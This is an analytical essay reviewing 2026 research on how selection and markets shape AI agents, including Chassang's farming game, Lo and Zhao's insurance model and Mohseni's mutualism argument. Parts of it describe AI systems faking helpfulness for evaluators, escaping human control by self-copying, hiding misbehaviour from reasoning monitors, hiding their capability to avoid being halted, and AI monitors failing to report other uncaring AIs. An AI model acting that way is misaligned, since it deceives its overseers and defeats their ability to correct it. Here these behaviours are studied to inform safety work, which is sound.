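Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think it resembles animal domestication more than evolution in the wild. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose the docile ones, even when the breeders compete ruthlessly with each other. AI engineers also choose with some foresight. They redesign whole systems instead of waiting for small random changes, and they borrow features from rival products, which mixes the lines of descent that selection acts on. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI systems that "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision could become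 a grave danger.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They are more worried that a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem one. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that breeding can also go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genes. Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works.

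This last claim is doubtful for agents in a market. If the delivery company with the lying agent wins more shops, and other companies copy that agent's instructions, the lies affect how many copies there are, whatever the agent's goals are.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on agents that did not know they were competing. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their written instructions, did arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents about the money, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

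In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Accuracy there fell from 37 to 10 percent, because agents that wrote out less of their reasoning paid less and made more mistakes. One surviving instruction read "Silence is mandatory". In a control where agents were replaced at random, accuracy if anything drifted upward, so rewording the instructions does not alone explain the fall.

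The second market was harsh. An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Customers in this market also paid in full for wrong answers, which few real customers would do if they could tell the answers were wrong. Selection can thus preserve or even increase good conduct when someone checks it and pays for it. That condition holds for an honest agent whose customers notice its honesty, but not for an agent that gives to people who pay nothing.

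### The farming game

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether agents could sustain this unpaid care by policing one another. In the model, AI agents run farms, half of which grow barley and half hops. Neither crop is useful alone. In each round, every barley farm meets a random hops farm, and if both agree to trade, each gets one unit of beer. Each farm then gives some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Farms die at random, and existing farms take over the vacant places in proportion to what they invested, passing on their principles. The humans only receive beer and can't reward generous farms or punish selfish ones, as real people might.

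A farm that gives away a share s of its beer has a fitness, or expected investment, of

fitness = (1 − s) × chance that its trade goes through

and the share of the population that each type makes up changes according to the replicator equation:

rate of change = current share × (own fitness − average fitness) / average fitness

A type therefore spreads if it invests more than the average farm and shrinks if it invests less.

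Suppose 99 percent of the farms are altruists that give away half their beer, 1 percent are selfish, and everyone trades with everyone. An altruist invests 0.5 units and a selfish farm invests 1, so the average investment is 0.505. If one period is the time it takes for as many farms to die as the population contains, the selfish farms' share at first grows at a rate of 98 percent per period. After a little over five periods, half the farms are selfish, and the altruists' share keeps falling toward zero.

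This is a harder problem than the one human groups faced when they evolved to share. A tribe whose members share food with each other may outgrow its neighbours, so the group can get back some of what its generous members give up. Beer that goes to humans never comes back to the farms, so a population of only generous farms has less to invest than a population of only selfish ones.

### Why rules against selfishness unravel

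Farms could try to protect sharing by becoming first-order enforcers, which refuse to trade with farms that don't share. A second-order enforcer also refuses partners that lack the first-order rule, a third-order enforcer refuses partners that lack the second-order rule, and so on. Chassang proved that no finite number of such rules is enough to protect sharing.

The proof starts with the highest rule that anyone in the population follows. Nobody checks whether others follow it, because checking would require an even higher rule. A farm that drops the highest rule therefore loses no partners and may gain some. Once that rule is gone, the one below it becomes the highest and can disappear the same way. Eventually only the duty to share is left, and a farm that drops it can invest all its beer.

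For example, if there are no selfish farms around, a first-order enforcer that stops refusing selfish partners does as well as before. It has become a plain altruist, and plain altruists can become common by chance. If everyone who shares gives away half, a rare selfish farm will grow faster than the rest once plain altruists make up more than half of the population, because it can trade with enough of them to offset the enforcers' refusals.

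In this model, a population is evolutionarily stable only if it recovers, under the replicator equation, from any sufficiently small invasion by any possible mutant type. A population is not stable if some mutants do just as well as everyone else, because those mutants never disappear. An entirely selfish population is stable. A lone farm that shares half grows half as fast as its selfish neighbours, and a lone enforcer cannot grow at all because it refuses to trade with any of them.

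### Norm enforcers and the one-third threshold

Chassang's solution is a rule that refers to itself. A norm enforcer is an agent that keeps a norm and refuses to deal with those who break it or fail to enforce it. In the model, it shares beer with humans, follows all the lower rules, and refuses any partner that doesn't do the same, including applying this rule of refusal. Because the rule also protects itself, a mutant can't drop the highest rule without being refused. A rare mutant can trade only with other mutants, so it rarely makes any beer, while norm enforcers keep trading with each other. A population of norm enforcers is therefore evolutionarily stable and keeps giving beer to humans.

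This protection depends on how many farms of each type there are. If norm enforcers give away half their beer and refuse to trade with any selfish farm, each type can trade only with its own kind. The average investment per farm is then as follows.

| Selfish share of the population | Selfish farm invests | Norm enforcer invests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 30 percent | 0.30 | 0.35 |
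| 40 percent | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 90 percent | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Selfish farms and norm enforcers grow equally fast when selfish farms make up one third of the population. Above that share, selfish farms grow faster and take over. The general threshold is (1 − s)/(2 − s), where s is the share of their beer that norm enforcers give away, so more generous norms are easier to overthrow. Norm enforcers that gave away a tenth of their beer could withstand a selfish minority of up to 47 percent, while those that gave away nine tenths would lose to any minority above 9 percent.

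Populations of language models can also have several possible end states. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applied the replicator equation to the results of repeated prisoner's dilemmas between models playing different personas. Without communication, an all-neutral population was a stable end state in 86 percent of the calculations, and an all-deceptive population was one in 26 percent. An all-benevolent population was a saddle point in 21 percent, meaning that the population could move toward it from some directions and away from it in others.

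The norm enforcers also refuse to trade with plain altruists, which give humans just as much beer but trade with anyone. In one version of the model, they refuse every partner whose rules differ from theirs, even if the difference is an improvement. Such a group could easily become a cartel that shuts out honest newcomers.

### What constant mutation does

The stability test assumes one small invasion, after which the population has as long as it needs to recover. Real populations are finite and mutations keep occurring, so a run of bad luck can carry selfish farms past the one-third mark. Chassang therefore applies a second test, stochastic stability. The number of farms, N, is fixed, and each farm has a small chance of mutating. In the long run, the population spends a definite fraction of its time in each possible state. A state is stochastically stable if its fraction doesn't shrink to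 zero as the mutation rate does.

The calculation is simplest with two types, norm enforcers and selfish farms, and one farm replaced at a time. Biologists call this a Moran process, and Zúñiga Bolívar used the same kind in the simulations with twelve agents. When mutations are very rare, the population is nearly always uniform. A single mutant appears, and its descendants either die out or take over before the next one arrives. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the long-run balance depends only on how likely each type is to take over from a single mutant:

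chance that one selfish farm takes over = (1/(2 − s))^(N − 1)

chance that one norm enforcer takes over = ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N − 1)

With ten farms and half the beer going to humans, a selfish mutant has a 2.6 percent chance of taking over a population of norm enforcers, while a norm enforcer has a 1 in 19,683 chance of taking over a selfish population. The second chance is 1/512 of the first, so the population consists of norm enforcers 1/513 of the time, or about 0.2 percent. If norm enforcers gave away only a tenth of their beer, they would make up the population 28 percent of the time. With 100 farms, giving away a tenth would reduce that to 0.003 percent.

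These figures give the eventual balance, which may take a very long time to reach. In a population of 100 norm enforcers that give away half, a single selfish mutant has about a 1 in 270 quadrillion chance of taking over. Even if a new mutant appeared every second, and each line died out before the next began, a takeover would take more than eight billion years on average. Selfish mutants that appear one at a time therefore pose little threat to large populations of norm enforcers. These populations are vulnerable when many farms mutate at once, because together the mutants can reach one third without having to grow from a single farm.

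### Enforcers that wait until they are numerous

Norm enforcers do worst when they are rare, because they give away half of what they make and refuse to trade with nearly everyone they meet. Chassang's pragmatic norm enforcers avoid both problems by behaving like selfish farms, trading with everyone and giving humans nothing, until their share of the population reaches a first threshold, which must be at least half. Above that threshold they trade only with each other. They start sharing with humans only above a second threshold, and the amount rises to its full level at a third.

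Chassang proved that these agents spend at least half of the long run in full control of a two-type population if the second threshold, where sharing starts, is at least 1/(2 − s). Here s is the full amount they will eventually share. If they will eventually share half, they can start once they make up two thirds of the population, the point at which norm enforcers who share half grow as fast as selfish farms. Below two thirds, the pragmatists keep all their beer, and above it they have enough trading partners to make up for what they give away. They therefore never grow more slowly than selfish farms, whatever the population mix, as the proof requires.

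In a numerical check, Chassang set the thresholds at 50, 85 and 95 percent. Applying the model's formulas to ten farms with these thresholds gives a striking contrast:

| Ten farms, full sharing at one half | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one selfish mutant takes over from them | 2.6 percent | 0.15 percent |
| Chance that one of them takes over a selfish population | 0.005 percent | 14 percent |
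| Share of the long run in which they hold every farm | 0.2 percent | 99 percent |

Pragmatists do so much better mainly because they can recover from near extinction. When rare, they behave exactly like the selfish majority, so their numbers rise or fall by chance. If they happen to exceed half the population, they start to exclude the others and gain an advantage.

The calculation assumes that a selfish farm is as likely to turn into a pragmatist as the reverse. Chassang calls this kind of symmetry optimistic, since there are many more ways to weaken a written principle than to rediscover it. In the example with ten farms, losses would have to be about 95 times as common as rediscoveries before the two types were equally common in the long run. But a random rewrite is probably far more than 100 times as likely to damage a pragmatic code as to produce a complete one. Chassang also added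 plain altruists as a third type in a population of 30, and pragmatists still did much better than the other enforcers.

### The experiment with language models

To test whether the theory applies to real AI agents, Chassang had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, run 100 farms for 100 rounds. Each farm had a constitution, a short list of principles that the model consulted before every decision. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution. The altruists' constitution required them to return at least half their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. The enforcers' constitution added a rule against trading with anyone not committed to returning at least 40 percent, and the norm enforcers' also required trading partners to follow that same rule.

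Farms could see their partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade. Each round, 40 farms died and the successful ones passed their constitutions on to the replacements. Each farm also had a 25 percent chance that the model would rewrite one principle from scratch, using only the events of the latest round. The model then revised every constitution to add useful observations, such as which colour of seed gave the best harvest. A constitution could hold ten principles of up to 50 words each, so farming tips left less room for duties to humans.

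The pragmatic constitution differed from the theory. It told a farm to give humans half its beer if its trading partner was committed to sharing, and 30 percent otherwise. The farm also learned what share of all beer had gone to humans in the previous round. If that share was below 40 percent, the farm relaxed its trading rules and required only that partners give something. The table shows averages over ten runs for each constitution.

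| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer made | Trades refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9 percent | 2,371 | 17,016 | 0.9 percent |
| Enforcer | 21.6 percent | 3,412 | 15,787 | 8.2 percent |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7 percent | 3,472 | 13,034 | 23.7 percent |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0 percent | 4,334 | 13,162 | 23.5 percent |

Alignment, which Chassang measures as the share of beer given to humans, declined over time under all four constitutions, though enforcement slowed the decline. All began with a rule to give humans at least half, either unconditionally or whenever the partner also shared. By the last 20 rounds, the first three groups were giving about 6 percent. The pragmatists gave more than the enforcers and norm enforcers at every stage, but their giving also declined.

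Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than simple enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades that there was less to share. Pragmatists refused just as many trades and still delivered 25 percent more beer than norm enforcers. With ten runs per constitution, the evidence for this advantage is borderline (a p-value of about 5 percent). Pragmatists also came first with two other models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-5-mini, which makes the advantage more convincing, although Chassang ran gpt-5-mini only once in each of two versions. The order of the others was less consistent, and in one version simple enforcers gave humans more than norm enforcers did.

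Few farms became completely selfish. Their promises to humans became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds and growth. Refusals lasted longer than generosity, and many trades still failed at the end of the runs, when humans were getting very little. A group of agents may therefore keep excluding outsiders after it has mostly abandoned its reason for excluding them.

The pragmatic farms were also more generous in bad times than the theory recommends. A farm that gives 30 percent when it meets a selfish partner invests 70 units for every 100 that a selfish farm can invest, so it loses ground whenever it is outnumbered. This generosity kept some beer going to humans, but it means Chassang's proof of stability doesn't cover these farms. Repetition may also explain part of their success. The pragmatic constitution mentioned returning beer to humans in three of its five principles,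 while the altruists' constitution mentioned it in one of two. A pragmatic farm that lost one of these principles still had two others to remind the model to return beer.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Chassang's agents can see each other's constitutions. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how much can depend on such visibility. In their model, firms buy machines that make both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software determines how much of its output becomes new machines, which carry the same software. If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines that divert too much output to their own reproduction sell for less and firms use fewer of them, which keeps production efficient. But if buyers' signal of performance is even slightly noisy, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only more machines and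 people consume nothing.

The reason is that small deviations are disproportionately hard to detect. Suppose a machine that diverts an extra 10 percent of its output gains 10 points of growth but loses 20 to lower prices. A machine that diverts an extra 1 percent might gain 1 point and lose only 0.2, so it spreads. Its level of diversion becomes the new standard, and the next small deviation starts from there.

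The enforcers in Chassang's theory avoid this because they notice and punish every shortfall, however small. The farms in the experiment tolerated some shortfall, since their norm was to give away half but their trading rule accepted anyone committed to 40 percent. A farm could therefore cut its gift from 50 to 40 percent, keep its trading partners, and invest 20 percent more. A stated commitment can also differ from what an agent does. Chassang notes that companies may publish a constitution and still be unable to show that it governs every decision, at least without revealing trade secrets. One alternative is to judge partners by their observed choices. Another is to train agents to recognise and report misconduct, much as civilians who feel safe may inform on insurgents hiding among them.

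Exclusion also works only while agents need each other. If a selfish farm could brew beer alone, other farms' refusal to trade would not hurt it. In the model with half shared, a single selfish farm would outgrow the norm enforcers if it could make more than half as much beer alone as by trading. Chassang accepts that policing by trading partners fails if production becomes concentrated in a few large, self-sufficient firms. A market dominated by a few AI model providers need not have this problem, because agents built on the same AI model can follow different principles. But those agents may still share that model's weaknesses and drift in the same direction.

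Chassang chose an extremely high mutation rate and a high death rate to make evolution faster and the simulations cheaper. Each round, each of the ten places in a constitution had a 2.5 percent chance of being randomly rewritten. Even if generosity were no disadvantage, a sharing rule would have had only about an 8 percent chance of escaping this for 100 rounds, and the general revisions made its survival even less likely. Chassang did not run a control in which chance alone decided which farms expanded, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with their arithmetic agents. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the decline came from selection and how much from careless editing. The distinction matters because a developer could prevent careless editing by locking the principles that concern people and letting agents revise only their notes on seeds, but selection among farms with different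 locked principles would continue.

Agents can also pick up principles without inheriting them. Boudry and Friederich think that borrowing between lineages weakens natural selection, but Chassang points out that bacteria spread antibiotic resistance by swapping small rings of DNA, sometimes between species. In an incident in the summer of 2026, AI agents passed methods and goals to each other through a shared message board without copying themselves. A selfish principle that spreads this way could reach one third of a population much faster than one that spreads only when the agents holding it multiply.

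### Has an agent that suspends its generosity kept its values?

Chassang argues that a principle can still be meaningful if an agent follows it only when the agent can survive doing so. Unconditional generosity may help people less in the long run, because the agents that practise it disappear. On this view, a pragmatic farm that gives nothing during a selfish era is like a charity that suspends its grants during a financial crisis so that it can resume them later.

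The comparison is fair as far as the agent's aims go, since its constitution still requires it to share. But selection doesn't preserve a rule that no agent uses. While pragmatists are a minority, one that loses its sharing rule grows exactly as fast as one that keeps it. By the time pragmatists are numerous enough to resume sharing, many generations later, most of them could have lost the rule. Chassang's two-type model leaves this out because every farm in it is either fully pragmatic or fully selfish.

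Pragmatism helps most in preventing agents from being displaced and least in ensuring that their values still govern what happens. With the thresholds in Chassang's numerical check, a population that is 80 percent pragmatic gives humans no beer. People who depended on it would go without until the pragmatists gained another few percent, which might take generations. A guaranteed minimum, like the 30 percent in the experiment, would protect people better, but it would make the agents that provide it easier to displace.

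Outsiders also cannot tell a patient pragmatist from a selfish agent by watching what each gives. A selfish agent can claim to be waiting for better times, and a sincere one has an incentive to keep deciding that times are not yet good enough. Developers who promise caution only if their rivals do the same face a similar suspicion. Fixing the thresholds in advance and tying them to a figure others can check would help, as was done in Chassang's experiment with the average share of beer given to humans.

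A cooperative, non-coercive agent can suspend its gifts and still be cooperative, because it has no obligation to give away half of what it makes. It can't suspend its honesty in the same way, because a lie wrongs the person who believes it however many other liars there are. An honest agent that is outnumbered could instead cut back on whatever its commitments don't require, such as charity. It could also deal only with partners it can check, and use what it saves to make up for what it loses by telling the truth.

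## Human support as an advantage for cooperative systems

People decide which AI systems to buy, fund, repair, copy and retire, so a system that treats them well may end up with more money, computing power and successors than a ruthless rival. Chassang's farming game leaves out this advantage, because the people in it receive beer and can do nothing in return.

Human support gives cooperative AI systems an advantage only if it goes to the systems that earned it. An AI that helps keep the electricity grid running benefits every AI that uses electricity, including its competitors. Because it spends resources on this work and they don't, it falls behind. To gain an advantage, it needs people to treat it better than they treat its rivals.

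### Helpfulness as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how such treatment could affect selection. The individuals in the paper's model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of an AI model. Instances that share a policy, such as those of one company's model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts a few months to a year.

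In a normal cycle, an instance either puts everything it earns into making more instances, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or spends part of its earnings on a service to people, which they call aligned behaviour. Occasionally a shock disables the whole lineage at once, because its instances share the same software, hardware and power supply. The instances then survive only if someone repairs them, and people prefer to repair the ones that helped.

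Suppose shocks come in 2 percent of cycles, helping reduces an instance's earnings by 10 percent, people always know which instances helped, and the AI cannot repair itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. A lineage that always helps survives every shock but produces 10 percent fewer successors in every normal cycle. If only a fifth of a lineage's instances help, it produces 2 percent fewer successors in a normal cycle and keeps a fifth of its members after a shock. After 100 cycles with two shocks, this lineage is about 170 times as large as the one that always helps.

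Over many generations, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, because growth compounds and one terrible cycle can cancel many good ones. The share of helpful instances that maximises it is

best helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

where p is the chance of a shock and c is the cost of helping. People repair a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their support. The AI's own capacity for repair, as a fraction of what people can do, is h. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for repairs that go to instances that didn't help, and the third for repairs the AI can do itself. If the result is negative, no instance helps.

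With the same shocks and costs as before, the formula gives these shares of helpful instances, in percent:

| Accuracy of targeting | No self-repair | Self-repair at 5 percent of human capacity | At 10 percent | At 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 95 percent | 15 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 90 percent | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if the AI cannot repair itself at all, helping stops being worthwhile for it once people's targeting accuracy falls to about 85.5 percent. With perfect targeting, helping stops being worthwhile once the AI can do about 20 percent as much repair as people can.

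Steady rewards help cooperative systems much more than emergency repairs do. If people also give helpful instances extra money, data or hardware in normal cycles, and this makes up for what they lose by helping, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps. At 95 percent accuracy, a reward worth about 11 percent of ordinary earnings is enough.

The model assumes that the instances of a lineage decide independently whether to help. But copies of one AI model tend to behave alike, and if either all of them help or none do, the lineage cannot protect itself by having only a fifth of its members help. With the same figures and no steady rewards, people would then have to target their repairs with about 99.4 percent accuracy before helping benefited the lineage. If they achieved that accuracy, every instance would help.

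### How people lose their influence

A lineage can spend its earnings on its own backup systems instead of on people. Lo and Zhao found that selection favours whichever buys more repair for the same money. As the technology improves, helpfulness therefore stops abruptly, rather than fading gradually, once backup systems buy more repair than people do.

Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can repair only a fixed number of instances, each instance gets less help on average as the population grows, and even a weak capacity for self-repair matters more. This applies to repairs that need engineers or spare parts, but not to software patches, because the same patch can fix any number of copies.

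Someone also has to find out which systems deserve support, and this takes time and money. If checking keeps AI systems helpful, everybody benefits, including people who never check. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and people tend to provide too little of it because each would rather leave the work to others. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check have slightly fewer descendants than people who don't, and eventually disappear. That would take many human generations, but customers and companies could decide within a year to leave the checking to others.

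Checking can survive if the people who do it keep enough of the benefit, as a hospital might when it audits its own diagnostic system. Even then, a critical mass of people has to check, because a few careful customers don't change which behavior benefits an AI. In the example above, if careful people target their repairs perfectly and the rest choose theirs at random, about 71 percent of people have to be careful before helping leaves an AI better off.

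A dominant AI population that gives people some help may still leave them worse off. If self-directed AI activity harms people as much as helpful activity benefits them, roughly half of the AI population's activity has to be helpful to avoid this. The insurance motive in the example would make at most a fifth of it helpful.

An AI that cannot repair itself at all has a strong reason not to destroy people, whether or not it helps them. In Lo and Zhao's model, when the human population falls, such an AI has fewer people to repair it, so later shocks shrink it and people recover. If the AI can repair itself, people lose this protection and random shocks can determine the outcome. In 52 percent of 1,000 simulated histories that differed only in their shocks, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing.

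### Penalties that reward appearances

People can also punish systems that don't help by restricting where they run or denying them computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four ways an AI might respond. It can carry on as before, comply by giving up 10 percent of its growth to be genuinely helpful, give up 15 percent to look helpful to evaluators, or give up 20 percent to copy itself where people have no control. Evaluators misjudge 10 percent of the instances that carry on or comply, and they never catch those that fake helpfulness or escape. The table shows the percentage of its unpenalised growth that each type keeps.

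| Penalty for an instance judged self-directed | Carries on | Complies | Fakes | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| 30 percent | 73 | 87 | 85 | 80 |
| 90 percent | 19 | 82 | 85 | 80 |

Genuine compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. If the penalty is weaker, systems lose less by accepting it than by helping, and if it is stronger, helpful systems that are misjudged lose so much that faking becomes the better strategy.

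Better evaluation solves this problem more reliably than a carefully chosen penalty. No penalty would be too strong if evaluators made mistakes only 5 percent of the time. But if the disadvantage from faking were 11 percent instead of 15, no penalty would work. Lo and Zhao point to a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which models penalised for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning learned to hide it.

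Penalties also stop working when people can no longer impose them, although the decline in helpful behaviour may at first be slow enough to mistake for stability. Lo and Zhao simulated three AI populations after human control had ended. During the first human generation, on average at least 87 percent of AI behaviour was still helpful, even though selection was pushing the three populations toward 48, 38 and 20 percent.

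### What people can get by exchange alone

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues from four premises against the popular hope that people and AI will go on needing each other and so both keep gaining from the relationship. Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if both partners do better than they would without each other. The first premise, which follows from this definition, is that a mutualism with AI lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI.

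According to the second premise, people will be better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI cares enough about them. Mohseni derives this from a model in which people and an AI divide one unit of resources. With a share x, people's welfare is

welfare = 1 − e^(−productivity × x)

Before AI, people had all the resources and a productivity of 1, which gave them a welfare of about 0.63. If AI raises their productivity to 4, they reach the same welfare with a quarter of the resources.

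Whether an AI that cares nothing for people will leave them a quarter depends on its independence, the fraction of its output that it could produce without them. Suppose it would produce 100 units if it had all the resources and people's full cooperation. With an independence of 0.6, it would produce 60 alone. Leaving people a quarter of the resources reduces its output to 75, which is still better than 60, so both sides can gain. With an independence of 0.8, it would produce 80 alone and has no reason to deal. The general condition for mutual benefit through exchange is

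independence < 1 − the larger of (the share people need to be as well off as before, the share that keeps them able to cooperate)

If a quarter of the resources is enough for both purposes, exchange can keep people as well off as before only if the AI's independence is below 0.75. If people's productivity rose to 10, they would need only a tenth of the resources, and the limit could rise to 0.9. The AI's capability does not affect this limit, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with people and without them.

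Even when such a deal exists, people may not get it. Suppose a tenth of the resources is enough to keep them supplying what the AI needs, and they would be even worse off without a deal. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them only that tenth. With a productivity of 4, their welfare would be about 0.33, roughly half what it was before AI, even if the AI depended on them completely. Competition among people makes this worse. If the AI can buy the same labor from any of several groups, the groups will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

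People might also have leverage because they could damage the AI. A fully independent AI would leave them a quarter of the resources if it would lose more than a quarter of its potential output by refusing. This leverage is deterrence, and the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

Mohseni's third premise is that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. This is an assumption, and it could be false if AI keeps needing people for new tasks. As a warning, Mohseni notes that most of the working horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. If the premise is true, people will eventually depend on how much the AI cares about them. An AI whose goals require ever more resources would have to care about people almost as much as possible. Mohseni accepts that an AI with limited wants would need to care much less, and that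 one content to leave people's resources alone would not make them worse off.

The fourth premise is that this care lasts only while something reliably punishes AI variants that lack it. Suppose variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and a caring variant leaves people a quarter of its resources while an uncaring one leaves them nothing. Uncaring variants can spread unless the expected sanction, meaning the chance of detection multiplied by the share of resources lost, is at least a quarter. If monitors catch half of the uncaring variants and take half of what each of those has, the two types grow at the same rate. If monitors catch only 40 percent, the uncaring variants spread. Mohseni counts customers who leave and developers who retire a model as sanctions, so ordinary commercial choices could provide some of the punishment needed.

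The danger is greater if AI systems do the monitoring, because uncaring monitors won't report uncaring variants. If honest monitors would catch half the offenders and take everything those offenders have, caring variants can recover as long as uncaring ones make up less than half the population. Above half, too few honest monitors remain for caring variants to recover. Chassang's norm enforcers faced a similar threshold, since they had to outnumber selfish farms by two to one.

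### Rivalry among imperfect systems

Users can do surprisingly well with AI systems that don't share their goals, provided the systems are biased in different directions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two, and each aims for the patient's recovery but adds 0.2 to the value of prescribing its sponsor's drug. Averaging their goals adds 0.1 to the value of prescribing each drug, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

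This is an instance of the convex-hull condition. It requires that some weighted average of the AIs' goals, with no negative weights, match the user's goals to within a small error ε, whatever the user does and whatever the facts turn out to be. A constant difference between the two, such as the 0.1, is allowed, and nobody has to know the weights.

Each AI commits in advance to a rule for conversing with the user, who learns the rules and then acts. Collina and colleagues study the equilibria of this game, in which no AI can gain by changing its rule alone, and prove three results. First, if a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user the best action, a user who consults all the biased AIs does almost as well, losing at most 2ε. Second, if the user is less calculating, reports beliefs honestly and sometimes picks a slightly worse action, the result is close to the best possible, provided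 the user's information and the AIs' largely overlap. Third, if the user tests all the AIs and then deals only with the best one, the user loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned AI, and this result requires no assumption about information.

The last result can be proved by contradiction. Suppose the user did worse than it guarantees. Any AI could then win the user over by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would follow. In equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so the present outcome must be at least as good by each AI's goals as the one that is best for the user. The same must then hold for a weighted average of their goals. But that average is nearly the same as the user's goals, by which the present outcome is clearly worse, so the supposition is false.

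To see whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 reworded versions of one prompt. The mixture of versions that came closest to the verdicts under the original prompt had about half the error of the best single version. When they compared mixtures with average human ratings of films, the error fell by more than 70 percent. They also simulated small markets in which up to six AIs competed to be chosen by the user. The user never did worse than the theory predicted, and in most cases adding a second AI brought a significant gain.

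### Why the conclusions differ

In Collina and colleagues' model, the user makes the final decision. The drug companies' AIs want to influence a prescription, but only the doctor can write it. In Mohseni's model, the AI is a party to the bargain and can walk away. An AI that could treat patients without the doctor would have no reason to compete for the doctor's trust. The optimistic result therefore holds for systems that still need the person who is choosing. Mohseni expects this condition to fail, and Lo and Zhao expect selection to undermine it.

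The user in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* also knows how every AI will behave and responds optimally or nearly so. Lo and Zhao allow for mistakes, and in their example an error rate of 15 percent is enough to remove the reward for helping. Mohseni adds that the most capable systems may try to make themselves hard to judge. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning AI that values continuing to run has a reason to hide its ability.

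Competition corrects only the biases that AI systems don't share. If the doctor could also prescribe no drug, both drug companies' AIs would be biased against that option, and no weighted average of their goals would remove the bias. Adding a third drug company's AI would not help the doctor, but adding one sponsored by a health insurer might. A shared interest in using more computing power or escaping supervision would cause the same problem on a larger scale.

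### Do buyers reward trustworthy systems?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that people value trustworthiness but often choose assistants for other reasons. In June, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Among users who ranked both assistants in each pair, 59 percent trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 66 percent trusted it more than Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7 percent of users, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT and 25 percent for Gemini. When users chose between hypothetical plans, price was the main reason for 38 percent of the choices.

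Many users also lack the information they need to reward good conduct. More than 80 percent told Zou they worried about how companies used their conversations, but about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations. Trust seems to come largely from experience. Among people who had heard of Claude but not used it, 41 percent ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76 percent of its users, although people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

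It is uncertain how much people would pay for trust. Zou's respondents valued a guarantee that no human would read their conversations at $11.20 a month. In another survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median respondent would pay $8.99 a month for an AI agent's help with work, the highest figure for any kind of task. One privacy feature is unlikely to be worth more than the whole service, so neither amount should be taken literally. The second survey also found that people who trust AI more are more likely to pay for an agent, but among those willing to pay, people with more trust do not offer significantly more. But distrust can lower what people will pay. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that people may pay less for products an AI recommends when its profit motive is obvious.

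Public anger can move customers much faster. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give up what it saw as its ethical limits in a dispute with the Pentagon, and OpenAI replaced it on a contract. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the contract's value at up to $200 million. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the country. Consumers and the government thus favored different companies, and a policy analyst quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the government's possible responses "potentially crippling" for Anthropic. The download figures cover only a few days, and ChatGPT was still far ahead in Zou's survey that June.

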